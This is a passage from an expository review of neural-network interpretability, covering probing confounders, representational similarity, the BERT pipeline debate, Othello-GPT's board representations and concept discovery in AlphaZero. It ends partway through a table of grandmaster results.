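Some researchers get ideas about an unfamiliar network by comparing it with one they understand. A common tool is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists also use to compare networks with brains. For each system, the researcher records the activations for a set of inputs and tabulates the distance between each pair of activations. The correlation between the two tables measures how similar the systems are. The method doesn't require the systems to have the same number of units, or any unit in one to match a unit in the other.

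Experiments with planted features show that this method can rank networks in the wrong order. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. A researcher who borrowed a list of candidate features from the most similar network would therefore have left out the hard ones.

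Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how this can happen. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden activation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so Q changes the hidden activations without changing any output. They used this freedom to arrange the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network went on solving its task. However, they also found that a network whose outputs must withstand random changes to its weights has much less freedom, and its similarity table has to reflect the task. How much real training pushes networks towards such solutions is an open question.

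Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a more optimistic result in *Contravariance Theory*: if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with as few units as it requires, and their activations in adjacent layers are the same up to a linear map, then their individual units must match too. In that case, the choice of similarity measure matters little. But the planted network has far more units than it needs. Its penultimate layer has 64 units, and only two dimensions of that layer can affect the two outputs.

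Evidence from large language models is closer to the planted results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared pairs of models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment, a related measure that reaches 1 when activations have the same geometry. Pairs averaged 0.951 when they gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same answer. In a separate comparison, untrained models scored higher with one another than trained ones did, so much of the similarity must come from the architecture and the input. The study confirms that similarity is a poor guide to what models compute, but it doesn't test whether easy features cause the similarity, because it did not identify the features involved.

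*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes a measure that may do better by comparing only the dimensions that matter for a task. In its simulations, representational similarity analysis soon plateaued as shared but irrelevant variation masked the relevant part, while the new measure did not. But researchers have to specify the task to use it, which again means choosing what to look for.

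### Homomorphic encryption: computing without a visible representation

The hard feature was at least readable along one direction. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with information that has no readable form at all. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original data.

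A toy cipher shows the principle. It replaces each number with the remainder after dividing its cube by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The cipher also turns 8, the product of 2 and 4, into 17. A machine that stored only 8, 31 and 17 would therefore have multiplied 2 by 4 without storing that calculation in unencrypted form. This cipher handles only multiplication and is easy to break, but full schemes are secure and can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

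If a network computed with homomorphically encrypted features, every step of its computation would be present in its activations, but even a researcher who had guessed the right feature couldn't find it with a plot or a linear probe. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks do this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar computational demands may push networks towards simpler formats. The example shows only that a network could, in principle, compute with a feature without representing it in a readable form, so any confidence that networks have readable representations must come from evidence about how they learn.

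### The effect on a candidate list

Researchers usually choose candidate features to test by looking at plots, clusters of inputs, the most active units or a better-understood network. In the networks with planted features, all of these sources pointed mainly to features that were simple, learned early or common. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects others that matter just as much. Sparse autoencoders may share this bias, because training them to minimise reconstruction error favours capturing high-variance features first.

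Intervening on these candidates would confirm that the easy feature matters but would not reveal the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask another's contribution, making the first appear to be the only cause of the behaviour.

A probe can find the hard feature once someone names it. This is certain in the planted network, because the output for the hard feature is itself a linear classifier on the penultimate layer and is always right, so a linear probe with the same weights would be too. More generally, Barez and colleagues report that principal component analysis is usually worse than simple supervised methods at detecting concepts. Low variance therefore does little to weaken a probe trained on the right feature.

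But choosing what to probe for is hard. Even a researcher who knew that the feature was the parity of four of the 32 inputs (whether their sum is odd) would have 35,960 sets to try. A nearly correct guess would give little sign of being close, because the parity of three of the right inputs is statistically independent of the parity of all four. Traces of intermediate steps might reveal the feature, but only to someone already testing for sums of inputs.

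Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour instead. In the planted network, a researcher could see that the easy feature explains only one of the two outputs, then work backwards from the other. This works because each feature has its own output. A language model has no separate output for politeness or for a hidden policy, so its unexplained behaviour is much harder to isolate.

### From small networks to large ones

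Experiments on small networks can prove that a standard analysis can miss a feature the network uses, but not how often this happens in large networks. The planted features were few and independent, and each had its own output. A language model has many entangled features that jointly affect a single prediction, and their meaning can change with context. Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps in deeper networks and little effect of width, but they tested only toy sizes. They also cite a study of ResNets trained on photographs, which found that the networks tended to learn simpler features earlier and relied on them more in their decisions, although complex features still contributed.

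Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, confirmed that variance is a poor guide to importance in language models. At one point in GPT-2, 2 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Keeping only the top 256 components in the middle layers preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 47 to 145. Keeping only the top eight raised it to 3,441.

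The reason may differ from the one in the planted networks, however. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They trace it to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens and often depend little on what the text says. In these models the leading component is not an easy feature of the text, so a researcher who started there would learn even less about the text than in the planted case. Leaving out the first token reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it remained at 99.7%.

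The architecture may also determine whether a network learns a hard feature at all. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, planted parity features of adjustable difficulty and found that transformers were more robust to noisy labels than simple feed-forward networks but worse at learning the most complex features. The feed-forward networks also improved steadily with more data. The two types differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause. Still, a feature that one network uses may be absent from another trained on the same data, so the same list of candidate features may not work for both.

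## How a chosen feature gets credit for one left off the list

If a feature missing from the list usually occurs together with one on the list, a probe for the listed feature can succeed by detecting the missing one. The study then omits a feature that the network represents and wrongly credits the listed feature for the probe's success.

### A worked example

Suppose a network's activation contains only one yes-or-no feature, u, written as 1 or 0. A researcher who has never thought of u probes for another feature, z, which the network does not represent. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and the two agree on 90% of them. In 1,000 inputs, the counts are:

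| | z = 1 | z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **u = 1** | 450 | 50 |
| **u = 0** | 50 | 450 |

The probe does best by predicting z = 1 whenever u = 1, which is right for 900 inputs, so it scores 90% on a feature that the network does not have. Held-out inputs from the same source give the same score, so testing on them doesn't reveal the mistake.

A regression can go wrong in the same way. Let y be the activation, and suppose it could depend on both features:

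y = βz + γu + e,

where e is noise unrelated to either. In this network β = 0 and γ = 1. A researcher who leaves out u and regresses y on z alone estimates the slope b = Cov(z, y) / Var(z). Substituting the expression for y gives the omitted-variable formula:

b = β + γ · Cov(z, u) / Var(z).

The covariance of z and u is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance of z is 0.25, so their ratio is 0.8. The estimate is therefore 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, although the true effect of z is 0. The table gives the same answer, because u averages 0.9 when z = 1 and 0.1 when z = 0, a difference of 0.8.

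The bias can also hide a real effect. If β were 0.8 and γ were −1, the estimate would be 0, and z would appear not to matter.

On 1,000 inputs where z and u are independent, with 250 in each cell, the same probe is right on 500, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The covariance is 0, and the regression correctly gives z no effect. Adding u to the original regression would also remove the bias, although both methods require the researcher to think of u first. Because z and u differ on only 100 of the original 1,000 inputs, the researcher would need about 2.8 times as many inputs, or 1 / (1 − 0.8²), to estimate the effect of z as precisely as with independent features.

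The tense data from Conneau and colleagues have this structure, where u is the most common tense in the sentence. Main-verb tense agrees with u 95.2% of the time, so a regression that left out u would give main-verb tense an effect of about 0.90, even if the network represented only u.

### Probes that detect an absent concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) created this situation with real text in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in the dataset often contain negation words such as "no" and "never", so they trained it only on examples without those words so that the network would not rely on negation.

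They then probed this network for negation on several datasets where negation and contradiction agreed to different degrees. When the two agreed half the time, the probe scored about 50%, correctly indicating that the network did not encode negation. The probe's accuracy rose with the agreement because it was detecting contradiction instead. The same pattern appeared in a network trained to spot number words in artificial sentences, which they probed for sentence length. In a network that did encode the probed concept, accuracy started at about 94.5% and still rose with the correlation, making the evidence look stronger than it was.

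Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use u even if the network also represents z perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest training example. Standard training on separable data tends towards the same solution. The small example below shows the problem, using activations with one coordinate for z and one for u.

| z coordinate | u coordinate | Correct label for z |
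|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | No |
| −3 | 1 | No |

A probe that reads only the z coordinate labels all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates gets sums of 2, 2, −2 and −2, so it also labels them correctly, with a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the sum, which gives u as much weight as z. The signs of the two coordinates agree in only half of the examples, so the features are uncorrelated overall, but agreement in the examples nearest the dividing line is enough to give u this weight.

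### Deleting the wrong feature

Amnesic probing deletes the direction that a probe has found, so an impure probe causes it to delete part of other features too. In the example above, the probe's direction is (1, 1). Deleting it turns the activation (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2). Suppose the network's output depends only on the sign of the u coordinate. That coordinate is now zero for two of the four inputs, so the network can do no better than chance on them, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using z. The deletion also makes the new u coordinate depend on the old z coordinate, so the network now uses z when it didn't before.

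Kumar and colleagues observed both effects. They repeatedly deleted negation from the network that did not use it, which should have left its answers about contradiction unchanged. Instead, accuracy fell to 50% in every dataset where negation and contradiction were correlated. Accuracy fell below 60% on two tasks with Twitter posts, where the deleted concepts were the author's gender and race. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial sentences with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after several deletions. By then, changing only the sentence length shifted the network's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the deletions.

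Elazar and colleagues had recognised that deletion might remove correlated properties along with the intended one. To check for this, they gave BERT the correct labels back after each deletion and retrained its final step. If the labels restored word prediction, they took the deleted property to account for the damage. Three of their six properties show how the results varied:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions | After giving back the labels |
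|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Deleting grammatical relation, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, lowered prediction accuracy the most. But the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions to delete it, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. Giving the labels back to the model did not fully restore accuracy, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

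Even a full recovery would not prove that the network used the property. In the worked example, the probe for z finds u, so deleting the probe's direction removes u. If the researcher then gives the network the correct values of z, the network can infer u from them 90% of the time. The labels would seem to repair most of the damage, even though the network never used z.

Probes sometimes find features that a network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. He also cites a 2021 finding by Charles Lovering and colleagues that models' predictions tended to follow properties that were easier to extract. A high probe score can therefore be a reason to investigate a feature further.

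### Properties that training did not require

A study can also credit the wrong part of a network's training for a feature. A probe may find tense in a network trained to compare sentences even if that task doesn't require tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making tense useless for the task.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied in this set, it could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. Then they probed all the networks using data from Conneau and colleagues, in which these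 properties do vary.

The results below are for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. The last two columns are for networks that learned their word vectors from scratch instead of starting with ready-made ones.

| Probed property | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant | Ordinary pairs, vectors from scratch | Property held constant, vectors from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
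| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points across the four types of network tested with pretrained vectors. Starting without those vectors lowered accuracy much more, so most of the information about tense probably came from the training that produced them. The automatic rules for selecting past-tense sentences matched the probing labels only 89% of the time, so the control probably left some variation in tense.

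Ravichander and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by using an artificial task. The network read two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect c with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers reduced the size of the network's activations, the probe became less accurate while the network performed its task about equally well, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain more irrelevant information. The probe's accuracy correctly indicated that the network encoded c, but it would have been wrong to infer that the task required c.

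### Did BERT rediscover the classical pipeline?

Similar problems affect one of the best-known findings about BERT. Language software traditionally worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, identified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and then matched expressions that referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that information for these stages appears in BERT's layers in the same order.

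They trained probes for eight tasks, giving each probe access to one more layer at a time. If S_l is the score with all layers up to l, the gain from layer l is Δ_l = S_l − S_(l−1). They summarised each task by its expected layer:

expected layer = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l.

For example, a probe that gains 6 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 10 has an expected layer of (2 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 4. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on how much weight a probe put on each layer, gave the same order. The order was also similar in the smaller, 12-layer version of BERT.

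Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned that it did not show how BERT used the information. They also noticed that individual sentences could depart from the order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes first classified Toronto as a place. They classified it as a team only in later layers, after labeling it as the thing being "smoked".

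Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, identified context length as a variable missing from the comparison. Context length is the number of tokens from the start to the end of the words being labelled. A name usually takes up a few adjacent tokens, while two expressions that refer to the same person may be far apart. For four of the seven tasks, including coreference, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. A task could therefore appear late partly because its examples were long.

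This can reverse the apparent order of two features. Suppose names have an expected layer of 4 in short examples and 7 in long ones, while grammatical relations have 3 and 6. Relations come earlier at both lengths. But if all the names are short and all the relations are long, names average 4 and relations average 6, so relations seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT when they compared names spanning 3 to 5 tokens with relations spanning 9 or more.

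To remove the effect of length, they compared tasks t₁ and t₂ as if both had the lengths found in t₁:

gap = Σ_c [E(l | c, t₂) − E(l | c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁),

where c is the context length and E(l | c, t) is the expected layer for task t at that length. This adjustment made the gap between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger and shrank another by 86%. By choosing a different mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 rankings of the seven tasks. There are 5,040 conceivable rankings, so the data still ruled out most of them, but the order in any one dataset depends partly on which examples it happens to contain.

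Other results weaken the claim of a pipeline. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) concluded that the evidence did not establish a pipeline-like separation between layers. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) found that the layers encoding syntactic and semantic information differed between categories of words. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that ELECTRA, a related model with a different training objective, tended to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers.

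Elazar and colleagues deleted information at each layer of the 12-layer BERT. Deleting part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than deleting random directions did, although the pipeline would place part of speech early. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, the most important layers were around 3 and 12. These results may be partly due to correlated features that the deletions also removed, so they are better evidence against a simple pipeline than for any other order.

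Tenney and colleagues took their tasks from the traditional pipeline, so their study could only arrange its familiar stages. That choice did not guarantee the order they found, since the five tasks in the reported progression could have come out in 120 different orders. But if BERT has a stage with no counterpart in older software, no probe tested for it, and its effects may have been credited to a familiar stage that uses similar information.

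The datasets and BERT's training text were also all in English. English relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom, whereas some languages use word endings. In those languages, a model might need less context to identify semantic roles and might do so in earlier layers. Slobodkin et al. and Elazar et al. also used English data, so their criticisms don't settle whether the order holds in other languages. The safest conclusion is that simpler labels tended to become decodable in earlier layers of BERT on these English datasets, which is a much narrower claim than that BERT processes language in the classical stages.

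### Remedies for confounders that someone has named

A confounder is a variable, such as u or context length, that makes another variable appear to have an effect. Control tasks, balanced data and interventions can protect a study against confounders, but usually only those its designers have thought of.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. The control task gives each distinct word the same random label, such as one of 45 parts of speech, wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words.

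This check changed the interpretation of ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers. Probes for part of speech were 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer may make individual words easier for a probe to recognise without representing part of speech any better. This could also help explain why part of speech appeared so early in BERT, where probes got 89% of the labels right before the first layer had processed any context.

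But the check does not detect u in the worked example. A probe that reads u scores 90% on z and about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity is 40 points, which makes it an excellent probe for z by this standard.

Balanced data would expose the problem if the researcher knew to balance z against u. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features have 1,024. At 100 inputs per combination, a study would need 102,400 inputs, slightly more than the training set for the tense task. Even balancing the labels may not be enough, since the probe in the margin example used u although its four activations were balanced.

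Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring how a classifier performs where a correlation breaks down. For a probe, these are the inputs where z and u disagree. If A is its accuracy on them and A* is the accuracy of a probe that cannot use u, their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − A / A*|.

In the worked example, the probe is wrong on every such input, so A = 0 and ψ = 1. Calculating the score requires labels for u. Without them, a researcher can still read the inputs the probe gets wrong and look for something they share. That might reveal u, but only if people can recognise u in the text.

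Interventions on activations can make the problem worse if they rely on an impure probe. Kumar and colleagues instead recommend making pairs of inputs that differ only in the chosen concept. This avoids finding the concept's direction first, but someone must still judge whether anything else relevant changed. For example, a person rewriting a sentence in the past tense might also replace "now" with "then", and the network might respond to that word instead of the verb.

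### Defining a concept without leaking the label

Making such pairs is harder for abstract concepts, which have no simple grammatical marker. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) develops a partly automatic method and uses it for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The method is meant to prevent label leakage, in which an incidental pattern in the examples gives away the correct label.

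The researchers started with 30,000 short passages from public-domain books, chosen without regard to the four concepts. For each concept, they wrote a definition, then prompted GPT-4o to write two versions of each passage, one with the concept and one without, both keeping the original's structure. The prompts also varied the setting, from workplaces to sport and politics, so that a probe could not succeed by, for example, associating ambition with business.

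Next, a separately prompted classifier relabelled every example. Abdelwahab and colleagues refined its prompt until it agreed with at least 90% of a set of 360 or more human labels. They kept a pair only if its two versions received opposite labels, leaving 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept. Linear probes trained on these datasets detected the concepts well above chance in seven open-weight models. The probes still achieved good accuracy on activations compressed to fewer than 80 numbers, so they did not need thousands of adjustable weights.

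The matched structure removes many obvious clues, but the two versions in a pair can still differ in more than the concept. In one pair about ambition, the speaker in the positive version aims for a million followers this year, while someone in the negative version needs followers to see something. Only the positive version contains a number and a deadline. If many pairs follow this pattern, a probe could learn to detect numerical targets and miss ambition expressed in other ways.

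The study's controls might not reveal this. The researchers proposed training probes on random labels or on activations from random text, and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy. The probe's accuracy would drop in both controls whether it had learned ambition or numerical targets. To tell the two apart, someone would have to suspect numerical targets and write examples of ambition without them, as well as examples of numerical targets unrelated to ambition.

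## Game and arithmetic networks whose own variables surprised researchers

A researcher can define a concept well and label it without error, but still choose one that the network doesn't use. This mistake is easier to detect in board games and arithmetic than in ordinary text, because anyone can calculate the position of every piece or the correct sum. In several networks trained on such tasks, the first variable researchers tried was similar to one the network used, but different enough to mislead them.

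### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, one player places black discs and the other white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can therefore change discs far across the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes calculation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one per playable square, and the network was never given a board or the rules. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million randomly generated games. To check that it had not memorised games, they chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any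 game that began with it. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The best linear probe was right for 79.6% of squares, not much better than the 73.3% that a linear probe reached on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3%, against 74.6% on the untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. They concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

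Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labelled each square by whether its disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), or whether it was empty. They also ran the colour probes again for comparison:

| Labels | Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
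|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Guess the most common state of that square at that move | 61.8% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear probe | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the non-linear probe had done with the old ones. Intervening also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding a multiple of a single direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced average errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

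The earlier interventions had also worked, but they could not show that the labels were a poor fit. Within a single move, the player whose turn it is doesn't change, so changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing whether it is "mine". The two descriptions differ only across moves, where the direction for "mine" stays fixed while a direction for "black" would have to reverse every turn.

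### Why a linear probe for colour fails

Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign:

| Whose turn | Whose disc | m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black's | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
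| White's | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
| White's | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

Suppose an activation contains just these two numbers. A linear probe calculates w₁m + w₂t + b and answers "black" if the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding these gives b > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0,

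which gives b < 0. No linear probe can do both. If the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with m and with t, so training would give both of them a weight of zero and leave the probe guessing. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a two-input version of the parity feature in the planted networks.

A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units:

max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) = |m + t|,

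which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Such a probe works out the colour itself from ownership and turn. This is probably how the non-linear probe reached 98.7% on Othello-GPT, although the high score looked like evidence that the network stored colour in a complicated form.

The example also roughly explains the linear probe's 75% accuracy. A linear probe can easily tell empty squares from occupied ones, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. On average over a 60-move game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that identified all of those and guessed the colours of the other 34 would be right on about 47 squares, or 73%.

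A researcher who used only the linear colour probe would have concluded that the network kept track of where the discs were but hardly of their colours. The non-linear probe showed that the network did track colours, but wrongly suggested that it stored the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues point out that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. If a network that calculates gravity stored the square of the distance between two objects, one researcher could call it a non-linear representation of distance and another a linear representation of squared distance.

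### Finding the better labels

Neel Nanda found the new labels by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to fire on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player, so labelling squares by owner instead of colour reduces the two patterns to one.

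Further checks supported the same conclusion. A linear colour probe trained only on odd moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked fairly well on even moves when its black and white answers were swapped. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, used only the player's own moves, while others used only the opponent's.

In hindsight, ownership suits the task better than colour. The rules treat both players alike, so swapping every disc's colour and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that tracks ownership can therefore apply the same rules on every turn. Black and white are natural labels for a spectator, and Nanda and colleagues describe choosing them as "projecting our preconceptions".

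The discovery took a few days, but it relied on finding a neuron with a readable pattern. A larger network with more superposition may have no single neuron whose pattern is as clear.

### What the board leaves out

A probe can read 99.6% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT, but Nanda and colleagues found that the model also represents which discs the latest move has flipped, and that this feature affects its moves. A linear probe detected flipped discs with an F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, of up to 97.1%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the average number of errors on the correspondingly altered board from 1.69 to 0.49.

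The researchers had not expected Othello-GPT to represent which discs each move flips. A program that updated its board after every move would need that information, but Othello-GPT cannot work that way, because passing an updated board from one move to the next would take about 60 layers for a full game and it has eight. The researchers treat the flips as a clue to how the network calculates the board, but they have not worked out the whole mechanism.

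From about move 30, the network's legal moves were often correct in an earlier layer than its board, and this became more common as the game went on. This was another surprise, because a network that uses the board to find legal moves should compute the board first. For each position, the researchers found the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which applying the network's final output step gave the correct legal moves. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

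Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves. The network may therefore need only simpler features, such as whether a player's discs surround an empty square, but Nanda and colleagues did not identify them. The network's representation of the board still mattered, because editing it after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, or makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it later.

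In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes detect only some of the interesting properties of such a network and miss, for example, how it represents the squares in relation to one another. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that aligned one model's activations with another's. One version of the test did this without information about which activations came from the same position. On randomly generated games, the similarity after this alignment ranged from 73% to 97% across seven pairs of models. In the examples they plotted, the square whose representation was most similar to that of the model's top choice was next to that choice on the board.

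This method doesn't need a list of candidate features, but like the similarity measures tried on the planted networks, it doesn't show which features two networks share. The models compared had each trained on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many random games chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so high similarity evidently doesn't require an accurate representation of the board.

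### Chess: a long list of human concepts

Chess players have names for many concepts, so a study of a chess network can begin with a long list of candidates. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested its neural network for the components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and for 116 concepts of their own, which ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to measures of how freely the pieces can move.

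The researchers trained linear probes for each concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. Many concepts became decodable after about 32,000 training steps, though few perfectly. One could reasonably conclude that AlphaZero had rediscovered much of human chess knowledge.

Probe accuracy typically rose through the first ten of AlphaZero's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features they didn't probe for. A list of features that works well for the first half of a network may therefore be of little use for the second half. Decodability also changed during training, with Stockfish's measure of threats becoming easier to decode and then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger.

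The errors of a probe for Stockfish's overall score suggested that AlphaZero was looking ahead, which the probe wasn't meant to measure. The team examined the positions where the probe was furthest off. In all 12 of those where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's activations seemed to account for a capture that had not happened yet. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to do this, because a separate part of the program searches through exchanges before scoring the position.

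McGrath and colleagues also searched without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. If each row of a table A holds one activation, the method finds two smaller tables with

A ≈ WH,

where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a factor, and W gives the amount of each factor in each activation. Some factors matched concepts that people recognise, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The search avoided the need for a list but left the researchers with candidates they could not name.

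### Chess: concepts taken from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, looked specifically for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the continuation it preferred with a worse one. They then looked for the sparsest non-zero direction v such that

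v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding activation in the worse one. They reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something. AlphaZero's own preferences thus took the place of human labels.

Most of the directions were of little use, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared how well each direction could be rebuilt from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of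 the remaining candidates. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
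|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
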